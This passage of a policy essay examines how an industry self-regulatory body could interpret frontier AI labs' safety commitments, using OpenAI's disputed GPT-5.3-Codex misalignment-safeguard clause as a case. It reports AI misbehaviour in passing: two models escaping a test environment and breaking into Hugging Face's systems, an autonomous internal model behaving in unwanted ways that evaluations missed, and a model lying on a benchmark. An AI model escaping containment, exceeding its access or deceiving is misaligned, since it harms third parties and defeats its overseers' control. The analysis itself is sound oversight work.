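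The plan was popular with people who seldom agree. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. It is easier to agree on a body that tests for dangerous capabilities than on one that rules that a particular company has broken its commitments.

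### A body under the SEC

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. In July, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it.

The administration had recently imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed another model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. The plan was meant to give developers more certainty and to address Wall Street firms' worries about AI-assisted hacking.

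Both industries would have had a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks would be a useful counterweight in disputes about hacking, because they would suffer if a developer read its cybersecurity commitments loosely. They would have less reason to argue about commitments on biological weapons.

The story left the plan's funding, required tests and exact role for the SEC unclear, and gave no details of membership, the board or how standards and commitments would be interpreted. Thomas says the SEC has unmatched experience with SROs but objects that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. If Congress extended the SEC's current rules to AI unchanged, the new body's staff could answer questions by letter without the SEC approving each answer. An agency with few AI specialists would find it hard to spot bad answers.

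### Why the federal version stalled

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted a body with federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to the technology news site The Information, as cited in Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body, according to Gold (2026), *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. It is unclear how much influence this advice had.

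An executive order might only have started the process. Thomas thinks Congress has to pass a law to make membership mandatory and the SRO's rules binding. He suggests that the president could meanwhile use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilization, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust law. CAISI would approve the resulting guidelines, and the government could buy AI only from companies that followed them. That would at least have given a public agency a say in the developers' standards from the start.

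The White House instead made a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in September, in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, that the accord had raised questions about enforcement even before its release.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published the first deadlines in early December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work.

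The administration also has more direct influence over releases. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's approach in October as a "de facto" licensing system, based on a framework the administration had not published. Under such a system, the government's interpretation of a safety commitment may matter most, and outsiders cannot examine it. The public cannot contest decisions made under an unpublished federal framework or by an industry committee.

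### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. The idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

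Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). As Stan summarized the reports, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had considered several well-known people for chief executive. Nobody had yet explained how SAFA would enforce its standards.

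SAFA's obvious starting point would be the commitments its founders have already made. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use the word "acceptable", and SAFA could give it a common meaning. If SAFA decided that the risk of misuse is acceptable only if trained testers fail to get past a model's safeguards in 99 of 100 attempts, the standard would be much clearer than either company's current text. It would also amend the commitments, because nobody could have worked out that number from the word "acceptable". FINRA would have to file such a change with the SEC, and the public could comment on it, whereas SAFA would have no agency to file it with.

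A common standard would still have some value without an agency. Each founder would find it harder to defend a private reading that differed from the one it had helped write, and journalists could compare its conduct with a more precise text. But a company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave, and customers and the public would have no right of appeal.

SAFA's readings would not bind the courts. If California's attorney general sued a developer under SB 53 for breaking its framework, the judge could interpret the framework differently. The developer would probably cite SAFA's reading as evidence of how the industry understood the wording. An industry that wanted some protection against such lawsuits would therefore have a reason to write lenient readings early.

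By early December, the companies did not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a charter, so SAFA's membership, board and funding remained unclear. Unless SAFA starts work before the end of the month, the companies will have to hire auditors under the White House accord before there is a body to certify them. Those auditors may have to decide for themselves what each developer promised.

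### Who could overrule the body?

The plans differ most in what would happen after the body interpreted a standard or commitment. The table shows who could reject its interpretation, as far as each plan makes this clear.

| Proposal | Who could overrule the body's reading | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | A new federal agency | The agency has the final say over rules and penalties |
| Thomas, July | A supervisor in the Commerce Department, then a federal court | Appeals from penalties, after the SRO's own board; the supervisor also approves new rules |
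| Google | Probably the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department | Google cites bodies whose agencies have an "ultimate veto", but sets out no appeals |
| Hassabis | Possibly a federal agency | Federal oversight, with no details |
| Bessent | Possibly the SEC | The SEC's role was unclear |
| SAFA | No government agency | The companies planned it without government oversight |

Thomas's July plan has the clearest route for getting the supervisor to review an interpretation, but only a developer accused of a violation would use it. A lenient interpretation would stand unless the supervisor learned of it and enforced the rules itself. Requiring the supervisor to approve general interpretations in advance, as FERC does, would largely prevent this.

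### The cartel objection

Three large competitors that write common standards could be accused of forming a cartel. They might set requirements that smaller companies cannot afford, or agree on lenient interpretations that save all three money. Tech Policy Press raises a related concern about Google's proposal, arguing that Google is also "helping define what counts as an AI problem". A body can interpret only the commitments within its remit, so companies that choose the remit can exclude some of their promises.

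On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Walker (2026) discussed whether the FARO was an attempt to build a "regulatory moat". Walker replied that its designers should learn from existing bodies about boards and incentives, but standards could keep pace with the technology only if people at the cutting edge helped write them. His reply explains why the industry should take part, but not what would stop it from excluding rivals.

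Thomas argues more convincingly that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of complying with safety rules would add little to the obstacles a newcomer faces. Newcomers and their investors could also object to a rule during public comment, before it took effect, and the supervising agency could reject the rule.

The second half of this answer doesn't work for SAFA, which would have no supervising agency. SAFA also doesn't appear to have the antitrust exemption that Thomas thinks an SRO needs. If its three founders agreed on when each must delay a release, a competitor or customer could challenge the agreement in court. That risk might make the founders avoid the questions on which outsiders most want a common answer. The cartel objection is therefore considerably stronger against SAFA than against the supervised bodies.

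### Can Congress copy FINRA?

The Cato Institute thinks a single FINRA for AI would gradually turn into a government agency. The SEC at first kept its powers over the exchanges in reserve, but it has taken much more control since. An AI body that could block a model worth billions of dollars would probably come under similar control, partly because the Constitution requires close supervision of private bodies with that much power. The added approvals and appeals would then remove the speed that justified using a private body.

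Cato would instead have Congress charter several specialized bodies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. The bodies would develop tests and carry out audits. A federal agency would make any decision to punish a developer or block a model, or at least promptly review the decision before it took effect. CAISI would set the thresholds for frontier models and a minimum level of evaluation.

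The supervising agencies would know their subjects better than the SEC knows biology. But several bodies might interpret the same promise differently. If a model reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for both hacking and biology, the cybersecurity body might allow small training runs during a "halt" while the biology body forbade them. Cato already wants CAISI to handle questions that need a uniform answer, and Congress could also have CAISI define shared terms.

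The grid's history gives some reason to doubt that supervision must slow interpretation. FERC's review accounted for less than a quarter of the time Duke Energy waited for an answer to its question about laptops. An AI body could save more time by dropping the industry ballot than by avoiding public review, although a remand would still add months.

### Should the government set the standards?

ARI's objection applies to all of these plans, because it thinks companies that benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* also criticizes the current alternative, in which the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants the government to set binding standards instead of intervening case by case.

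Members of Congress have moved in that direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, comes closest to ARI's position. Under it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

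The other two bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organizations to evaluate models. MONITOR would require approval before a release, while FRONTIER would not set binding federal safety standards. Private organizations could therefore influence what a standard means in practice, even without an industry SRO.

Under the SAFE AI Act, a developer could not avoid a strict interpretation by rewriting its framework, because the standard would belong to the government. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three bills has become law, so for now developers' own promises remain the main text to interpret.

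Government standards can be vague too. A rival plan from OpenAI would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a security think tank, criticized the plan's phrase "critical safety incident" as vague. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. The institute also noted that CAISI could not block a release under the plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

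Defenders of an SRO can also point to the government's lack of staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's AI safety center, which seems to be CAISI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research by November. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

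These problems are a good argument against giving the center sole responsibility for AI standards now, and an equally good one against Thomas's plan, which would make an expanded version of the center the supervisor. An SRO can hire the experts the government lacks, but the agency supervising it still needs enough experts to recognize a bad interpretation. Congress would have to pay for that expertise under either approach.

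### Who pays for the definitions

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a FINRA-style body could work, but they do not want the industry and the White House to design it alone. They want a small coalition of research, civil-society and technical organizations to help design it. They compare industry-funded testing to the credit ratings that banks paid for before the 2008 financial crisis. They add that a majority of public members on the board might not be enough, because those members' interests can change.

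Nguyen and colleagues would split the work into three parts with separate funding. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested." Developers would pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would evaluate the models. The proposal would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups.

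Interpretation belongs with the first part, since deciding what "acceptable" means is close to defining "safe". Hassabis would reply that a body needs industry money to hire world-class experts and run large-scale tests, and Thomas considers money from Congress unstable. Both have a point about testing, which requires enormous computing power. A panel that interprets commitments would need little computing power and perhaps a few dozen well-paid people, so foundations or a small public fund could pay for it. Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the neutral money would come from.

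The panel would also need evidence. Developers now decide which outside evaluators see their models, usually one release at a time and under nondisclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues want multiyear agreements that tie developers' funding to model access, including access to unreleased models, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. Even with independent funding, the panel would need a separate right to see records. Without it, the panel could rule on whether small training runs are consistent with a halt, but it would have to rely on the developer's account of their size.

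## A disputed OpenAI safety commitment taken through both processes

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and a watchdog group accused it of skipping safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous clause. No outside body had the job of deciding who was right. NERC and FINRA have procedures for settling such disputes over their own rules, but those procedures are less suited to a text that one company wrote and can rewrite.

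### The disputed clause

A table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the risks created by each level of dangerous capability and the safeguards the company will require. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For such a model, OpenAI promises to require safeguards "against misalignment" that meet its High standard "for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a model that acts against its developers' wishes and are separate from those that deal with misuse by users.

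The entry on safeguards does not mention autonomy, but in the entry on risk beside it, OpenAI warns that, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass its technical restrictions might undermine its ability to manage every other risk. A model with long-range autonomy can carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

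GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, argued that this was enough to trigger the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

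OpenAI gave its reading in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model on February 5. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High model needed the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions. It also said it had no evidence yet that GPT-5.3-Codex was that autonomous.

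A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The clause covers use inside OpenAI, which began before the release that most of the public argument was about. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI's developers announced the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug the model's own training. If that use was large-scale, then under the Midas Project's reading OpenAI would have needed the safeguards in place before February 5.

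It is also unclear which document the law covers. OpenAI uses its separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In that document's section on safety mitigations, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures but does not repeat the disputed clause. The document is undated, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had adopted it by February. Fortune was inconsistent on this point, calling OpenAI's commitments legally binding in February but calling the Preparedness Framework voluntary in July (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

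### Which reading fits the text

OpenAI can reasonably argue from the structure of its framework that a less autonomous model does not need protection against a risk that arises only when a model is autonomous. The framework's table describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", and the process for choosing them starts by identifying how the risk could arise in a planned deployment.

At least one reader also found the wording unclear long before there was a model to defend. In April 2025 AI Lab Watch, which is highly critical of OpenAI, wrote that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. A footnote added that the safeguards might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. That footnote is good evidence against the view of Mowshowitz and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, that the clause is unambiguous.

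Still, the Midas Project's reading fits the wording better. OpenAI wrote other conditions directly into the safeguards entry, such as "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment", but did not add one about autonomy.

An appendix gives further support. It lists five claims a developer can make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and one or more of them can be enough. One claim is that the model cannot act autonomously. The cybersecurity row is the only row in the table that requires these safeguards. If the requirement never applied to a model without autonomy, OpenAI would have had little reason to list lack of autonomy as a way of meeting it.

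This suggests a reading between the two, in which the requirement applies to every model that is High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI can meet it by showing that the model is not autonomous enough to cause the harm.

| Reading | When the requirement applies | What OpenAI had to show for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | Large-scale internal use of any model that is High in cybersecurity | That adequate misalignment safeguards were in place |
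| OpenAI | The same use, but only if the model also has long-range autonomy | Nothing more, unless the evidence pointed to long-range autonomy |
| Middle | Large-scale internal use of any model that is High in cybersecurity | Adequate safeguards, or convincing evidence that the model lacked autonomy |

The middle reading fits the whole text best. In practice it differs from OpenAI's reading mainly in the burden of proof, which matters a great deal here. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, it admitted that it had no robust test, relied on proxies such as a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, and treated the lack of evidence of autonomy as enough. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have applied the same caution to both.

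The evidence on autonomy was mixed. CAISI saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, when the model stopped before solving a challenge, it had often given up or asked for hints, and the testers had to restart it.

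OpenAI could not have relied on its monitoring instead, because it reviewed internal sessions only after the fact. It acknowledged that such review would be inadequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

### A request under NERC's rules

This section is a thought experiment, since neither NERC nor FINRA has authority over AI commitments. Suppose that in February 2026 an AI body had NERC's procedure for interpreting standards, with a federal agency in FERC's role.

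Only a party that was directly and materially affected could ask for an interpretation. OpenAI would qualify, but The Midas Project might not, because the safeguards place no burden on it and protect it no more than anyone else. Hugging Face, another AI company, could have made a stronger case that it was affected in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. But the harm had already happened by then, so an AI body should let public-interest groups ask for interpretations.

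NERC takes questions about requirements, but the phrase "in conjunction with" is in a description of a risk. The Midas Project would therefore need to ask about the requirement itself, for example whether the misalignment requirement applies to every model that OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity. It could not ask whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, which is a question of fact, or whether OpenAI's monitoring was good enough, which is a question about compliance.

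Even a well-worded request might fail. NERC's committee can reject a question if the standard's wording is already plain. If an AI committee agreed with Mowshowitz and Calvin that OpenAI's clause was plain, it would reject the request, and OpenAI's critics would get no official ruling in their favor. NERC's committee can also reject a question that a planned revision will address, and OpenAI had already promised to clarify the clause. Under that rule, an AI developer could block requests about its own framework just by announcing a new version, whereas no power company controls the revision of a NERC standard.

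If the committee accepted the request, volunteers with relevant expertise would draft the answer, and many of them would work for OpenAI or its rivals. OpenAI's staff could explain what they meant by the clause, but they would be drafting a ruling on their employer. If they were excluded, rivals' employees might do most of the drafting.

The vote would work differently from NERC's because there are so few developers. Under NERC's formula, a segment of five developers would have half a vote. If the segments for business customers, security firms and public-interest groups each had a full vote and unanimously supported an answer, it would pass with 3 of 3.5 votes, or 86%, even if all five developers opposed it. The companies bound by the commitments could not vote themselves a lenient interpretation, which is an improvement on the ballot about Duke Energy's laptops. But voters who didn't have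 to comply might choose the strictest interpretation even if the text didn't support it.

The answer could be any of the three readings in the table, but it could not define long-range autonomy as, for example, eight hours of work without human help, because that would be an amendment.

The answer would take effect once the agency approved it. Suppose the Midas Project filed its request on February 10, the committee took two weeks to accept it, and the team produced a draft in a month. With one 45-day comment period, a ten-day final ballot and 60 days of agency review, the answer would take effect in mid-July, the month of the Hugging Face attack. That schedule is optimistic. Duke Energy's request took 32 months, and at that pace the answer would take effect in October 2028.

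The agency might also remand the interpretation. If voters chose OpenAI's reading, the agency could object that they had ignored the appendix. In 2010, FERC proposed accepting a narrow interpretation and ordering a stronger standard, but the agency could not do the same unless Congress had given it power over what developers promise.

### A letter under FINRA's rules

Now suppose the AI body's staff answered questions by letter, as FINRA's staff do. OpenAI could have written to them in January, before the release. It would have explained that it was treating a new model as High in cybersecurity, that its proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and that it monitored internal sessions only after the fact. It would have asked whether the clause let it use the model widely inside the company without further safeguards. OpenAI published its note on the ambiguity along with the model, so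 it must have noticed the problem at least shortly before the release.

The staff could answer within weeks. They might approve the plan on conditions, and FINRA's staff accepted ten when they let Hartford Funds show institutions the returns of other accounts. OpenAI's conditions might include having a person or another system check risky actions before the model carries them out, or testing each new version for autonomy. Such conditions could make internal use safer, but OpenAI's clause does not contain them, so the staff's letter would add to the commitment.

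The request might not get that far, because FINRA's staff want complete facts and OpenAI had no robust test for the fact that mattered most. The staff also refuse to advise on conduct that has already occurred, and OpenAI was already using early versions of the model internally. To get an answer about internal deployment, OpenAI would have had to ask before that use became large-scale, perhaps when few people outside the company knew the model existed. Nobody else could have commented, and the staff would have seen only OpenAI's account.

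After the release, the letter process would have been almost useless. FINRA's staff sometimes answer non-members, so the Midas Project could have written to them. But its question would have been about past conduct, and litigation was an obvious prospect because it had publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The staff would have refused on either ground. They would also have refused a request from OpenAI to approve what it had done.

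Either side could ask about OpenAI's next model instead. The staff's answer would not formally affect the February dispute, although people would read it as saying who had been right. An enforcement case would still have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Early advice could have prevented the dispute, but only OpenAI could have sought it in time.

### A promise with one author

A broker that gets an unwelcome letter from FINRA interpreting a rule cannot rewrite the rule, but OpenAI can change its own text once its internal advisory group has reviewed the change and its leadership has approved it. The FINRA letter may also help other firms bound by the same rule, while a ruling on OpenAI's clause would be of little use in interpreting Google DeepMind's framework or Anthropic's.

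Because OpenAI wrote the commitment, there is also a question of whose understanding of it should count. OpenAI is best placed to say what it meant, but it explained its meaning publicly only when it had a model that might not meet the stricter reading. When NERC interprets a standard, it can at least consult a public record of how the industry drafted it.

Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. An AI body could do the same and hold a developer to the stricter of two reasonable readings. This would encourage developers to write clearly, but also to promise less. Mowshowitz complains that SB 53 already has this effect, because it punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not having met them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes Anthropic's legal compliance framework as much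 thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher writes on behalf of the Midas Project, which has a stake in the argument, but developers do have an incentive to promise less.

A freeze on amendments while a request is pending would stop a developer from changing the text to avoid an answer, but it could also delay improvements. Under a freeze, a pending question about one clause might have held up the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. A rival could also file requests to keep a developer bound by text it finds inconvenient.

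A better rule would let developers amend their frameworks at any time but have the body judge each deployment by the version in force when it began. OpenAI could then have narrowed the clause, where its critics could see the change, before it used GPT-5.3-Codex widely, but a later amendment would not have applied to that deployment. This rule would be more complex, since the body might have to interpret several versions of every developer's framework. A developer could also weaken its text the day before a deployment, unless the rules required notice.

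A shared glossary would let one answer apply to several companies. If developers had agreed on what counts as long-range autonomy and how to test for it, OpenAI would have had a standard measure instead of improvised proxies. But each developer would have to adopt the glossary as an amendment, and they would probably agree only on definitions that all of them could already meet.

A glossary also would not have settled the main dispute, which was whether words in one part of a table limit the words beside them. A common layout would be more useful for that. For each commitment, the developer would state in one place what triggers it, what the developer must do, and what evidence would show that it had done so. Some commitments would fit the layout badly, and developers might leave out useful explanations for fear that someone would read them as conditions.

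A commitment that sets a precise limit can still be disputed. Gallagher recounts that xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A shared definition of lying would not have settled which models the promise covered.

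### Rivals and secret test results

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. In a NERC-style ballot, Anthropic would have had a vote on a clause that could restrict OpenAI's newest product. The companies were already arguing about each other's safety decisions, and an OpenAI researcher had publicly criticized how Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6.

The best remedy is to let competitors comment in public but leave the decision to a panel with no financial ties to any developer. Competitors would have a strong reason to point out technical mistakes, and publishing their comments would let others check them for bias. The panel would know less about current systems than the developers' own engineers, but interpreting this clause would mostly require careful reading. The panel would need much more technical knowledge to decide whether the model was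 autonomous.

That second task would also depend on confidential evidence. OpenAI published only a summary of its report on the model's cyber safeguards, because the full version contained details that attackers could use. The confidentiality is a serious obstacle for a FINRA-style letter, which depends on the facts of one case, but it matters much less for a NERC-style interpretation, because the clause is public.

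The body could therefore publish its interpretation with full reasons and have a few security-cleared experts apply it to the test results in private. The experts would publish their conclusion without the sensitive details. Outsiders could not fully check that conclusion, so a lenient expert could undo the effect of a strict interpretation. The supervising agency would therefore need access to the whole file.

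Leaving the assessment to the developer is riskier, even if its staff are honest. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. OpenAI would face similar pressure under its own reading of the clause, because finding that a model had long-range autonomy would trigger costly safeguards.

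### Answers that arrive in time

By July 2026 OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also treated as High in cybersecurity, but the disputed clause was still in force. The two models that attacked Hugging Face, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol, had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. If Johnston was right about the models, the clause required the safeguards under either side's reading.

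In another case that summer, OpenAI reported that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new evaluations and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

An interpretation of the clause could thus still have been useful after GPT-5.3-Codex was out of date, but a letter approving OpenAI's plans for that one model would have been much less useful by July. The body should interpret the clause in general terms, as NERC does, so that its answer lasts, and leave each model's test results to a separate decision.

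Some disputes end before any such process could finish. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. Google's framework promised new evaluations for an update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google replied that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later said it had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that users had already been using this new model during that week.

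To keep up, the body's staff could publish a provisional answer within, say, ten working days. The agency would then take public comments and have 60 days to confirm, change or cancel that answer. If the Midas Project had asked about GPT-5.3-Codex on February 10, it would have had a provisional answer by the end of the month and a final one around the end of April. Even the provisional answer would have come too late in Google's case, where there was only a week.

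Quick answers will sometimes be wrong. If the staff are too strict, the developer pays for safeguards it did not owe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the broader monitoring the company introduced that summer added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If the staff are too lenient, the developer might deploy a model that does harm before the agency can intervene. Provisional answers should therefore favor the strict reading when a mistake would be hard to reverse. That would tempt rivals and campaigners to file weak requests just to delay a deployment, so the staff would need the power to dismiss those quickly. The body should not impose fines until the agency has confirmed the answer, because a private body that punished companies based on its own reading could violate the private nondelegation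 doctrine.

The ambiguity would have been easiest to resolve in April 2025, when AI Lab Watch pointed it out. An AI body could invite questions whenever a developer published a new framework, and ask the developer to clarify the unclear passages before any model release depended on them. Even on the five-month NERC schedule, the body would have had an answer by that fall, well before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

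Such a review might also have caught an ambiguity in the framework's definition of Critical cyber capability, which includes finding exploits "of all severity levels". After the Hugging Face attack, Johnston thought it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough to count. The body would spend some time on clauses that never caused a dispute, and would still miss ambiguities that nobody noticed until a model exposed them.
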